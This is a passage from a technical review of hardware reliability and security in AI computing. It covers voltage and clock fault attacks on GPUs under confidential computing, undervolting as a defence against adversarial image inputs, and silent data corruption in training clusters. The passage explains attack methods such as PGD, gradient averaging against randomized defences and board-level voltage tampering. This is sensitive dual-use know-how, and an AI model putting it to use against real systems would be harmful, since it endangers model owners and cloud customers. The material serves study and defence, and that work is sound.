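Confidential mode seems to block the route that Lightning used. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that the customer's virtual machine holds the privileges needed to configure the GPU, and a firewall blocks the host from most of the GPU's control registers, the small memory locations that hold its settings. To test the firewall, they read all 4.2 million positions in the H100's register window from the host. In normal mode, 7.94% of the positions (about 330,000) returned a non-zero value, compared with 1,042 positions in confidential mode.

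NVIDIA has not published what those 1,042 fields do, and Gu and colleagues call on the company to explain why they remain visible. Their scan only read the registers, so it does not show whether the host can write to any of them or whether any affect the clock or voltage. The host cannot forge the encrypted commands that the driver sends to the GPU's control processor, but Gu and colleagues found that the host could reorder, repeat or omit them by changing unencrypted information about them. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

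Other routes bypass the driver. A server's management controller, a small separate computer that technicians use for remote maintenance, can normally monitor a GPU and control the server's power. According to the NVIDIA white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), confidential mode blocks this controller's access to customer data and lets it see only the general health of the card. The white paper lists software attacks and basic physical attacks among the threats that the mode covers, and excludes denial of service and sophisticated physical attacks. Its lists do not mention faults caused through voltage or clock. A command that lowers the voltage would presumably count as a software attack, but the white paper describes no specific protection against one.

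Later documents do not settle whether the host can still control a GPU's clocks and voltage in confidential mode. NVIDIA (2025) lists dozens of functions that do not work in this mode on its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, and the list includes no controls for clock, voltage or power limit. But the list covers what customers lose, so it is weak evidence about what the host keeps. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that on Blackwell systems the host still starts the virtual machines, assigns the GPUs and, on one multi-GPU system, manages the network that links them. The customer can verify the GPU's security mode, its readiness and the state of that network, but neither these checks nor a firmware signature would reveal a brief voltage dip during a computation.

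Wang and Oswald identify two ways an attacker might still reach the H100's voltage or clock. One is to break into the customer's virtual machine and use the driver there, which may be possible because researchers have found serious flaws in the CPU technology that protects such machines. The other is to tamper with the circuit board. In VoltPillager, an attack on Intel processors, researchers sent false messages over the wires between the processor and its voltage regulator. Wang and Oswald consider a similar attack on a GPU card possible, but they could not say whether it would work on an H100 or how the resulting faults would affect a model.

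Many research prototypes for protecting GPU programs are more exposed than the H100. Wang and Oswald note that several leave the part of the driver that controls DVFS outside the protected area, so a hostile host could change the voltage and clock as in Lightning.

### Closing the controls and checking the results

Qiu and colleagues first propose restricting the GPU to approved pairs of voltage and frequency. The hardware must enforce this restriction, because a hostile hypervisor could alter a rule that exists only in the driver. Each pair needs its full guardband, and the chip must also stay safe while switching between pairs. The restriction would therefore prevent useful undervolting. It would rule out the savings that Mendes and colleagues measured on AMD GPUs and the training method of Omidi and colleagues, which adjusts the voltage with standard driver tools.

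A lock that the owner can open would be less restrictive, but customers would need to be able to tell whether it is closed. Intel did something similar after the attacks on its enclaves. Wang and Oswald describe a setting that disables the software overclocking interface, and an update that includes the setting's state in the attestation report. A customer can then refuse to send secrets to a machine with the interface enabled. Wang and Oswald suggest the same approach for GPUs. It would not stop someone who tampers with the voltage regulator, so they also suggest circuits that monitor the supply and the clock for unusual changes.

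Restricting access to the driver needs less new hardware. Qiu and colleagues propose that the hypervisor and its guests should prove their identity before they can change a device's settings. The secret that proves identity is hard to store safely, because earlier fault attacks also broke into the protected areas of processors. They suggest storing it where only a separate management processor can read it, but they did not build or test this design. Cloud companies also need to limit power and heat, so a workable rule would let the host lower the power limit but not freely choose the voltage and frequency.

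Checking the results would help however the attacker caused the fault. For security, a checksum test should reject every mismatch larger than normal rounding error, including those that ReaLM tolerates. Shavette compares the sums on the CPU, so changes to the GPU's voltage and clock can't disrupt the comparison itself, although an attacker who controls the host might attack the CPU as well.

Matrix checksums leave the other steps unprotected. *Precision Strike* (Malik, Aydin and Aysu, 2025) attacked an image network on an FPGA at its last step, where the circuit picks the label with the highest score. A single clock disturbance was enough to produce a label of the attacker's choice. A checksum would not have detected the error, since the matrix products could all have been correct. Repeating this last step on the CPU would take very little time, since it only requires finding the largest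 number in a list.

An attacker who cannot get a wrong answer past the checks can still trigger them repeatedly, forcing the GPU to repeat its work or stop. Confidential computing is not meant to prevent this, because a hostile host can always switch off a customer's machine. For most customers, a delayed answer is less dangerous than a wrong one that looks normal.

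## Undervolting as a defence against adversarial inputs

An attacker who cannot control a chip's voltage or clock can still make a network fail by altering its input. Some researchers have proposed undervolting as a defence against these adversarial inputs, because timing errors might disrupt the attacker's carefully chosen changes. Two groups studied undervolting during image classification. In August 2026, Omidi and colleagues reported undervolting a GPU only while it trained the network.

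### How an attacker makes an adversarial input

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adversarial example as an image that is close to the original but that the network labels wrongly. One common measure of closeness is the largest change to any pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget ε of 0.031 lets the attacker change each value by up to 8 of 256 brightness levels.

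The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), builds up the change in small steps. It uses the gradient, which gives the effect of a slight change in each pixel on the network's loss, a measure of how wrong its answer is. Each step is

x(t+1) = P[x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t), y))]

Here x(t) is the image after t steps, y the correct label, L the loss and α the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, and P moves any pixel that exceeds the budget back to the limit.

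Many tiny changes can add up to a large effect. Suppose the score for the correct label is a weighted sum of the 3,072 values in a small colour picture, and every weight is 0.01 or −0.01. Changing each value by 0.031 in whichever direction reduces the score lowers it by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.031, or about 0.95. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically shift the score by only 0.017.

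PGD is a white-box attack: the attacker knows the network's weights and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker sees only the network's answers. One of the strongest defences against both is adversarial training, which adds adversarial inputs with their correct labels to the training data. It takes a lot of computation because it runs an attack at every training step.

### Why random errors might undo the attack

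Many attacks look for the smallest change to an image that makes the network mislabel it, so they stop just after the label changes. Suppose the correct label leads by 5 points on an ordinary image, and a wrong label leads by 0.1 after the attack. If timing errors shift that lead by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, they almost never change the label of the ordinary image but restore the correct label of the adversarial one in about 46% of runs.

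The attacker can respond by continuing the attack until the wrong label also leads by 5 points. *DNNShield* (2022) compared several defences that rely on approximate arithmetic, and most did fairly well when the network was only moderately confident in the wrong label. Those with a fixed error rate did not reliably detect high-confidence adversarial inputs.

### Errors during inference on an FPGA

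*Using Undervolting as an on-Device Defense Against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks* (Majumdar, Samavatian and colleagues, 2021) proposed two ways to use the errors. The first is to run the network once at low voltage and accept its answer, in the hope that errors will restore the correct label. The second is to run it at both normal and low voltage, and treat the image as adversarial if the two labels differ.

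The researchers lowered the voltage of a 16 nm Xilinx FPGA into its critical region, at about 0.66 to 0.65 V. The board's processor shared that supply, and the program that schedules the network's work crashed frequently. They instead flipped bits at random in the accelerator's 256 MAC units, and ran most of their tests in software with similar random flips. The software and the FPGA lost accuracy at similar rates, but the FPGA's errors in this comparison also seem to have been injected rather than caused by low voltage. Only the power measurements clearly come from an undervolted chip.

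The injected errors also reduced accuracy on ordinary images, which fell to almost zero with errors in 2% of outputs. Majumdar and colleagues recovered about 80% by briefly retraining the network with the errors present, using less than 0.6% of the training images. After retraining, the two-run method detected on average 90% of adversarial photographs and 77% of adversarial CIFAR-10 pictures. The single-run method restored the correct label for 50% to 55% of adversarial inputs.

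They also compared the two-run method with a median filter, a simple piece of software that smooths the image before a second run:

| Method | Ordinary photographs accepted | Adversarial photographs detected | Ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures accepted | Adversarial CIFAR-10 pictures detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undervolting errors | 92.9% | 85.2% | 93.5% | 81.3% |
| Median filter | 93.8% | 79.4% | 93.2% | 85.4% |
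| Both | 90.4% | 91.6% | 91.7% | 89.5% |

The filter worked about as well as the errors, and it needs neither randomness nor an unreliable chip. False alarms are a problem for both. If one photograph in 1,000 is adversarial and a detector rejects 7% of ordinary photographs, about 99% of its alarms will be false.

On the FPGA, the single-run method used 28% to 33% less energy than an unprotected network. The 28% saving was measured at 0.66 V, the upper end of the critical region, so most of it came from removing the guardband. The two-run method used about 70% more energy because it runs the network twice.

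Majumdar and colleagues also tested attackers who know about the defence. They expect errors to occur in different places on different chips, but always in the same places on a given chip. An attacker who practised on another simulated chip therefore prepared for the wrong errors, and the defence still detected 81% of the attacks at an error rate of 0.2%. They did not test an attacker who has the victim's own chip, or one who looks for changes that work across many chips.

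### Random faults measured on an Intel processor

In *SecureVolt*, Islam, Alouani and Khasawneh instead rely on errors that change from one run to the next. They lowered the voltage of an Intel laptop processor in steps of about 1 mV while it repeated the same multiplications at 2.2 GHz. Wrong products appeared between 103 and 145 mV below the normal voltage. Multiplying the same two numbers sometimes gave a correct product and sometimes a wrong one, and the positions of the wrong bits varied. Additions, subtractions, shifts and simple logical operations produced no errors.

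Everything they report about neural networks comes from simulation. They inserted random faults into the convolutional layers of five networks, at rates from one in a million to one in a thousand. These are the accuracies with a fault rate of one in 100,000. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that fools the network:

| Network and images | Ordinary, no faults | Ordinary, faults | Carlini–Wagner, no faults | Carlini–Wagner, faults | PGD, faults |
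|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 98.7% | 96.1% | 0% | 42.0% | 93% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 87.5% | 84.8% | 10.1% | 81.1% | 83% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 71.0% | 69.8% | 10.4% | 66.0% | 69% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 80.7% | 77.7% | 10.0% | 73.6% | 77% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 71.5% | 70.1% | 8.4% | 68.3% | 70% |

The protection depends on a narrow range of fault rates. AlexNet's accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack was 81.1% at a fault rate of one in 100,000, but only 14.7% at one in a million and 24.8% at one in 10,000. On the Intel processor, lowering the voltage by 3 mV raised the fault rate from one in a million to one in 100,000. A small drift in voltage or temperature could therefore remove most of the protection. Islam and colleagues accept that each chip needs its own calibration, and that the setting should change with temperature.

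With faults present, the networks did almost as well under PGD as on ordinary images. This could mean that the faults make the networks robust, or that the attack isn't working properly. Athalye and colleagues list several signs of a failing attack, including a white-box attack that does worse than a black-box one. White-box attackers have more information, so they should do at least as well. Islam and colleagues found that their white-box attacks did worse, and suggest that the faults disturbed the gradients.

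Another sign is that a larger budget does not help the attacker. At a fault rate of one in 10,000, LeNet-5's accuracy stayed at about 78% as the Carlini–Wagner budget rose to 1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 can turn every digit into the same grey square, which no classifier could label correctly 78% of the time.

A transfer test gives better evidence for the defence. Islam and colleagues used PGD to make adversarial inputs against a fault-free AlexNet, which then classified 16.8% of them correctly. At a fault rate of one in 100,000, the network classified 70.4% correctly. Disturbed gradients cannot explain this result, because the attacker computed the gradients without faults. But a real attacker who knew about the defence would take the faults into account.

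### Averaging over the errors

An attacker can remove most of the randomness by averaging. At each PGD step, the attacker runs the network k times with different random errors and follows the average gradient:

g = (1/k) · Σ ∇Lᵢ(x, y), summed over i = 1 to k

Averaging the gradient over k runs preserves the part common to all the runs and shrinks the random part by a factor of √k. Ten runs reduce the random part to about a third. A 100-step attack with ten runs per step needs 1,000 gradient calculations, which takes little compute for an image classifier.

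Athalye and colleagues used this method against stochastic activation pruning, a defence that randomly sets some activations to zero. With ten runs per step, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. They also attacked a defence that randomly resizes and pads each image. The strongest attack its designers tried had left accuracy at 32.8%. Averaging reduced it to 0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if it fooled the network ten times out of ten.

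Islam and colleagues repeated each measurement ten times and reported the spread, but they do not describe an attack that averages gradients. Their results therefore do not show that the defence would survive such an attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends also checking that the attack works when the random choices are fixed. If it fails, the attack itself is probably faulty.

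Errors that change from run to run also give an attacker more chances. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) points out that the attacker can submit the same image again. If the network labels the image correctly 90% of the time, the chance that it mislabels it at least once in ten tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

Lucas and colleagues also replaced the random noise in three published defences with noise that stayed the same for every input. Two were about as robust as before. The third's accuracy under attack fell from 88% to 67%, but alternating between just two noise patterns raised it to 83%. Most of the protection therefore came from other parts of the defences, such as cleaning up the image or combining several predictions.

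Experiments on analog chips also suggest that hardware noise can protect a network against adversarial inputs. These chips multiply by passing currents through memory cells, so nearly every result is slightly noisy. In *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024) tested an image network on a real chip and found it harder to fool than digital versions. Some of the advantage remained when the attacker had full access to the chip. In simulation, noise set once, when the weights were stored, was as protective as noise that changed with every operation.

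*On the Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks* (2021) describes earlier work in which access to the analog hardware removed much of the advantage. Analog hardware also adds noise to nearly every calculation, while undervolting causes occasional large errors when a carry arrives late, so the analog results are weak evidence of how well undervolting would work.

### Training at low voltage on an RTX 3090

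Omidi and colleagues avoid these problems by undervolting only during training. The finished network runs at nominal voltage, so it has no timing errors for an attacker to average away, and resubmitting an image should not help. They suggest that small errors during training act like the random noise engineers sometimes add on purpose, and make the network's answers less sensitive to changes in its input.

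They used an NVIDIA RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, and a standard tuning program that adjusts the voltage in 6 mV steps. For each network, they chose the lowest voltage at which training finished reliably:

| Network | Normal voltage | Training voltage | Clock | Reported power reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 1.031 V | 0.806 V | 1,980 MHz | 38.8% |
| VGG-6 | 1.031 V | 0.837 V | 1,980 MHz | 33.9% |
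| MobileNetV3 | 1.031 V | 0.806 V | 1,980 MHz | 38.8% |

The V² rule predicts reductions of 38.9% and 34.1%, almost exactly the reported figures. The reported savings are also identical for LeNet and MobileNetV3, although the two networks load a GPU very differently. The figures therefore look like calculations of the chip's switching power rather than measurements of the whole card, whose memory would not save as much power. Undervolted training on AMD GPUs had already saved energy with no clear sign of timing errors.

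The team trained each network with and without adversarial training, at both voltages, on MNIST or CIFAR-10. They then attacked the networks with 100-step PGD, increasing the budget until accuracy approached zero. In every comparison, including those with adversarial training, the network trained at low voltage was more accurate under attack, and the gap grew with the budget. The gain was smallest for MobileNetV3, the largest network, and Omidi and colleagues think its many layers absorb small errors.

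Accuracy fell to nearly zero at large budgets, so these attacks pass one of the checks that the simulated LeNet-5 attack failed. The team also seems to have generated new adversarial inputs for each network, though the paper does not say so outright. It assumes an attacker with full knowledge of the deployed network and says the whole procedure was repeated for the undervolted one. Reusing the first network's inputs would have made the second look more robust than it is, because inputs made against one network often work less well on another.

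### Did the timing errors cause the improvement?

Omidi and colleagues found the errors by multiplying the same two arrays of numbers a billion times at each voltage and comparing the results bit by bit. A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits that set its scale and 23 mantissa bits that hold its digits. Nearly all the differences were in the mantissa, mostly in its low-order bits. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit changes a number by about one part in ten million, while flipping an exponent bit at least doubles or halves it.

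This pattern differs from the errors in simulated MAC arrays, which often affect the high-order bits of a sum. Timing errors could still produce it, because the low mantissa bits come from the middle of the full product, where a multiplier has many partial results to add. But ordinary rounding can change the same bits when numbers are added in a different order. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A GPU splits long sums among many small processors, and in some programs the order in which they finish varies from run to run.

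Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, showed that this variation can change a network's answer even when the input stays the same. They estimate that standard tests can overstate accuracy under attack by up to 4.6% because the tests ignore this variation. If the multiplication test on the RTX 3090 included sums, the variation could also have caused some of its bit differences. Comparing two runs at nominal voltage would have settled the question, but Omidi and colleagues describe no such comparison.

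The errors also seem to be rare. The team needed a billion repetitions to measure them, and a trained network was almost equally accurate at both voltages. A network like LeNet needs about 0.4 million multiplications to classify a digit, and training takes roughly three times as many. If one multiplication in a billion went wrong, one pass through MNIST's 60,000 training images would contain about 70 wrong products, most of them only slightly off. That is far less than the constant noise in every operation that Omidi and colleagues describe.

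A tiny error at the start of training can produce a very different network, though not necessarily a more robust one. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) changed a single starting weight by the smallest amount that 32-bit arithmetic allows. The finished networks varied about as much as networks trained from different starting weights. Pairs of networks that differed only because of ordinary variation in GPU software disagreed on 10.5% of test images, compared with 10.7% for pairs with different starting weights.

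Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, also trained networks with all the random choices fixed. The spread in accuracy was still about 74% as large as when those choices varied. Omidi and colleagues used the same random choices and starting weights for both runs in each pair, but this would not have kept the two networks alike. They describe no repeated training runs or error bars, so a difference within any one pair could be due to chance.

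The consistent direction of the results is harder to dismiss. Three networks with two kinds of training give at least six comparisons, and undervolting did better in all of them. If each comparison were an independent coin toss, this would happen once in 64 attempts. Testing each pair at many budgets adds little to this evidence, because every test involves the same two networks.

Repeating the training would give a much clearer answer. If accuracy under attack typically varies by two percentage points between ordinary runs, reliably detecting a two-point improvement takes about 16 runs at each voltage. LeNet is small enough that these runs would take little compute. Further runs at nominal voltage, with software flipping the same low-order bits at the same rate, would show whether the timing errors themselves make the network more robust.

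## Faulty chips in AI clusters at normal settings

A few GPUs in AI clusters cause silent data corruption during training, returning wrong results without any alarm, even though they run at rated settings and have not been undervolted or overclocked. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta attributed six interruptions to it during 54 days of training Llama 3, and that Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (October 2026) lists it among the problems that Meta had to resolve on its new AMD training GPUs.

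Timing errors can explain some of these faults. Others have different causes, and operators often cannot tell which kind they have.

### How a chip can fail at its rated voltage and clock

A marginal defect is a flaw that slows a signal without blocking it, such as a poor contact between two wires. Suppose a path should take 85% of the clock period at 0.9 V, but a defect raises this to 92%. The chip still passes an ordinary test. Then thousands of arithmetic units start working at the same time, and the supply voltage droops by 10%, to 0.81 V. With the illustrative transistor constants used earlier, every gate slows by about 11%. The path now takes 102% of the clock period, so the chip stores a wrong value. Without the defect, it would take 94% and still work. The supply recovers nanoseconds later, and the chip computes correctly again.

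Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, report from Google that at least ten times as many defective chips escape factory tests and reach data centres as industry targets allow. Nobody yet knows why, and they call for faster diagnosis of defective chips to find out.

Ageing can gradually push a signal path past its timing limit. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Tests before deployment caught only 25% of them, while 40% began to fail about a year after deployment. Once a GPU had started making errors, it usually made more over time. The manufacturer's analysis suggests that heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of the arithmetic circuits. Higher resistance slows signals, so it could plausibly cause timing errors, but the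 analysis does not establish that it did.

### Voltage, frequency and temperature

Google's *Cores that don't count* (2021) gives the clearest operator's account of how voltage, frequency and temperature affect faulty chips, though it covers CPUs rather than AI accelerators. It describes cores whose error rates depend strongly on all three. Only some cores are very sensitive to frequency, and on some, a lower frequency increases the error rate.

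One possible reason is that DVFS lowers the voltage along with the clock. Suppose a defect raises the threshold voltage of every transistor on a path by 0.03 V, and without the defect the path would take 90% of the clock period at every DVFS setting. With the same constants as before, the defect slows the path by 7% at 0.9 V, so it takes 96% of the period and works. At 0.6 V, the defect slows it by 15%, so it takes 103% of the period and fails, even though the clock is slower. A bad contact that adds a fixed delay is more likely to cause failures at faster clock settings, because the delay takes up a larger share of a shorter period. A test at only one setting can therefore miss either defect.

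The effect of temperature also varies. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics* lists temperature among the conditions that trigger errors in accelerators, but the FPGA and GPU measurements showed that heat can speed up a circuit at low voltage and slow it down at high voltage.

Researchers studying GPUs in training clusters reported less about these settings because they mainly varied the workload. Zheng and colleagues found nothing unusual in the clock frequencies or temperatures of their defective GPUs, but they did find that errors depended on the data. One GPU multiplied matrices wrongly only when the inputs fell within certain ranges.

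Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, repeated one matrix multiplication about 920,000 times on another faulty ByteDance GPU. One correct result was about −8.6 × 10²⁰, but the GPU occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. Intermittent errors on identical inputs are consistent with a path that fails only during a voltage droop, but they do not prove that this was the cause.

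Some faults in the same clusters clearly had causes other than late signals in arithmetic circuits. Lei and colleagues traced one to a single flipped bit in GPU memory that the error-correcting code missed. One of Zheng and colleagues' GPUs gave wrong results in every 64-bit multiplication test and took 50 times as long as normal, which suggests much broader damage. Rerunning a failing workload with a slower clock and unchanged voltage would help to separate the causes, because it should eliminate timing errors but not errors from a permanently stuck bit.

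### Comparing faulty and healthy machines

Ma and colleagues measured what such faults do to a language model. A cloud company gave them access to 15 nodes (servers with several accelerators each) that had failed its tests because of silent data corruption, along with 15 healthy ones. They paired each faulty node with a healthy one and trained the same model on both. A compiler fixed the order of every operation, so any two healthy nodes gave bit-for-bit identical results. Any difference within a pair therefore came from the faulty hardware.

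Errors spread through later computation, so the team isolated them in two ways. In one test, they compared the faulty node's outputs with a healthy node's at every attention and feed-forward stage, then overwrote the faulty node's values with the correct ones before the next stage. In the other, they let errors spread through a whole training step and compared the two nodes' gradients, which determine how training changes each weight. They then copied the healthy node's weights to the faulty node before the next step.

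The nodes differed enormously:

| Node | Wrong values in attention outputs, on average | Largest gradient error, relative to the correct gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2.9% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 0.48% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.0016% | 3.7% |
| 14 | About 6 in 100 billion | 3.7% |
| 2 | None | 0.2% |

Errors were rare on most nodes but could be large. In the worst case, the wrong values in node 10's attention outputs were off by an average of 1,120 times the correct value. Such ratios can exaggerate the damage, because even a modest error is many times larger than a correct value close to zero. Relative errors in the gradients were much smaller.

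The two columns also come from different conditions. Checking every stage made the accelerators wait, which lowered their workload and probably prevented some errors. Node 14 rarely failed in that test, but its gradients were wrong at every step when the team compared the nodes less often. Nodes 10 and 11 made the most errors in the first few steps, which Ma and colleagues attribute to heavy system use at start-up. Zheng and colleagues saw error rates fall on two GPUs when they added monitoring code. A heavier load causes more heat and larger voltage droops, so this pattern fits timing errors, though other faults can also depend on load.

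### Normal loss, different weights

Ma and colleagues then trained models from scratch without correcting the errors. Every faulty node had nearly the same training loss as the healthy node, but its weights steadily drifted away from the healthy node's. Node 13 made no errors for the first 450 steps, but then its weights also began to drift quickly.

The drift was about equally fast on most nodes, however often they made errors. Ma and colleagues conclude that an error only starts the drift, and training then amplifies it. This agrees with Summers and Dinneen's finding that the smallest possible change to one starting weight can produce a very different network. Different weights are therefore poor evidence that a model has become worse.

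In a more practical test, the team fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B, adapting the already trained model to six sets of multiple-choice questions. Most faulty nodes produced models about as accurate as the healthy node's. On one set, CosmosQA, their answers differed from the healthy model's on at most 6.2% of questions, less than the 6.7% that changed when a healthy node trained on the same data in a different order.

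The exception was node 6, whose loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning on CosmosQA. Its finished model answered no questions correctly, while the healthy node's model answered 90.8% correctly. Other nodes had similar jumps earlier in training and recovered, so the damage depended partly on whether enough training remained to recover.

In these experiments, the faulty node did all the computation. In a large cluster, averaging its gradients with those of healthy nodes would dilute a small error, but an infinite value would remain infinite after averaging and spread to every node.

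### Which faults change a language model's text

Most single bit flips do not change a language model's output. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in the registers that hold the inputs of individual GPU instructions. They ran six small language models, with 0.1 to 3.2 billion parameters, on an NVIDIA A100. With one flip per run, 78.3% of runs finished with the correct output. The rest crashed or produced at least one different token, as did 85.6% of runs with eight flips. Eight independent flips would give almost the same figure, 1 − 0.783⁸ ≈ 86%, so the flips seem to act mostly independently.

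The position of the flipped bit had more effect on the text than on the crash rate:

| Flipped bit of a 32-bit register | Runs that crashed | Runs with changed text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 12, the low-order bits | About 17% on average | Below 1% |
| 16 to 28 | 17% to 33% | 0.3% to 1.2% |
| 30, the top exponent bit of a floating-point number | 18% to 30% | Up to 24% |

Crashes occur at every bit position because many registers hold memory addresses instead of data, and even a small change can make the program access an illegal address. Errors in numbers more often change the output text, especially when they affect the exponent. In one run, flipping bit 30 turned about 0.2 into 6.8 × 10³⁷. Flipping the sign bit did much less harm because later steps often masked the change.

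Matrix multiplication instructions, which make up most of a model's computation, were among the most robust, while instructions that compute addresses were among the most fragile. The final layer, which scores every possible next token, was the most vulnerable part of the model because few later steps remain to mask an error.

Chai and colleagues' percentages are for isolated flips, so they do not predict how often a defective GPU would change a model's text. A defective GPU can repeat its error thousands of times and corrupt several bits at once. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), a gate-level simulation of faults in a data-centre GPU, single-bit flips were a minority of the bit-flip errors.

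### Locating a faulty unit with test inputs

Operators can bypass a faulty unit in a systolic array if they know where it is. The column is easy to find because its total is wrong, but the row is harder to find because that total combines the products from every row. *FLARE* (Venkatasubramanian, Wan and Cadambe, 2026) identifies the row by giving each row a test input that shares no common factor with any other row's input.

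Suppose four rows receive the inputs 3, 5, 7 and 11, and the weight stored in the second row is too high by 2. The column total is then too high by 2 × 5 = 10. Of the four inputs, only 5 divides 10, so the fault must be in the second row. If the weight were too high by 3, the total would be too high by 15, which is divisible by both 3 and 5, so the fault could be in either of the first two rows. A second test with every input set to 1 would give the weight error, 3, and 15/3 = 5, which is the second row's input.

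With 16-bit numbers, one test finds the right row with a probability above 98% in arrays of up to 256 × 256 units, and a second test gives an exact answer. The method needs no extra hardware, and in simulation each test added at most two clock cycles, less than 0.1% of the time a typical matrix product takes on a large array. A single test works less well with 8-bit inputs, because there are only 31 primes up to 127, too few to give 256 rows inputs without common factors.

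FLARE covers only permanent faults in the registers that store weights, with at most one per column. The test also has to load a weight that exposes the fault, since a bit stuck at 1 has no effect when it should be 1. Timing errors violate the method's main assumption. If a late carry changes a column total by 8,388,608 (2²³), none of the four example inputs divides the error, so the test would show that the column was faulty but not which row. It would miss the fault if the test data did not make the carry late.

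### Detecting faults from the supply voltage

Meyers, Sadeghipour Roodsari and Tahoori (2026), in *Concurrent Fault Detection for Binary Neural Network Accelerators via On-Chip Voltage Monitoring*, look for faults by monitoring the supply voltage instead of checking results. A fault changes which circuits switch, which slightly changes the voltage. Because voltage affects signal delay, their sensor measures it by tracking how far a signal travels along a chain of wires in a fixed time.

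The detector divides the readings from each inference into short windows and adds up the readings in each. It compares every total with a threshold learned from healthy and faulty runs, then uses a weighted vote of the results to decide whether to flag the inference. A single vote can be unreliable. In one example, the detector flags 95% of faulty inferences but also 36% of healthy ones. If the votes are independent, requiring nine flags in 11 inferences cuts false alarms to about 0.3% and still catches 98% of persistent faults.

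The team tested small networks with one-bit weights and activations on two FPGA boards. By combining several inferences, the detector caught more than 99% of most types of injected fault without false alarms. It needed three to five inferences to detect stuck outputs in a small convolutional network and up to 25 in a fully connected one. The detector missed one case, a traffic-sign network with 1% of its weights flipped, but that network lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy. The detection logic used about 0.1% of the smaller FPGA's lookup tables. Four sensors used another 3.9%, though one would be enough.

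These injected faults were much more frequent than those in most of Ma and colleagues' nodes. Flipping 1% of a network's weights changes a large amount of switching, but the effect of one late carry among billions of operations would probably be indistinguishable from normal variation in the supply voltage. The method is more promising for severe, persistent faults in small devices than for rare errors in a training GPU.

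### What guardbands buy, and what tolerance hides

Large training jobs combine results from every chip at every step, so for a cluster operator, a guardband mainly protects against the worst of thousands of chips. If one chip in 10,000 is marginal, a job on 10,000 chips has a 63% chance of including at least one marginal chip. If a thinner guardband raised the share to one in 1,000, the job would include ten on average. A guardband does not protect against stuck bits or broken memory cells.

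Undervolting a cluster could waste more energy than it saves, because tracing rare errors takes a lot of computing. Zheng and colleagues estimate that if a fault visibly changes the loss in 0.1% of attempts, finding the faulty GPU by rerunning the job takes 29% as much computing as the full training run. That would cancel the 20% to 24% energy saving that Mendes and colleagues measured when training on undervolted GPUs.

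Neural networks' tolerance of small errors makes faulty chips harder to find. When Zheng and colleagues altered 10% of the values in a model's computation by up to 10%, the loss at first changed by less than 5%, and the difference became harder to see as training continued. Monitoring the loss and gradients caught only a quarter of the defective GPUs in their production data. The DNN Engine's Razor circuits count late signals even when the network's answers stay correct, but the standard monitors on these GPUs gave no such warning.

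Direct checks find many more faults. Lei and colleagues' system, AEGIS, uses checksums and compares calculations that training already performs twice. Over 35 million GPU-hours, it slowed training by 0.86% and found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. That rate equals about one incident every eight days for a job on 10,000 GPUs. Only three of the 18 had caused a visible failure. When the team later tested eight faulty machines, AEGIS detected all of them, while the manufacturer's diagnostic tests detected two.

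Ma and colleagues could not make checksums reliable in training, where rounding in 16-bit numbers can hide small errors. Lei and colleagues succeeded by adding up 32-bit values before rounding.

Damage also has to be noticed before it can be repaired. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, limited the harm from injected faults by repeating the latest training step whenever an update looked suspicious. A fault too mild to look suspicious would not trigger the repeat. The GPU would stay in service while its error rate grew, and the operator might first learn of the defect from a ruined model like node 6's.
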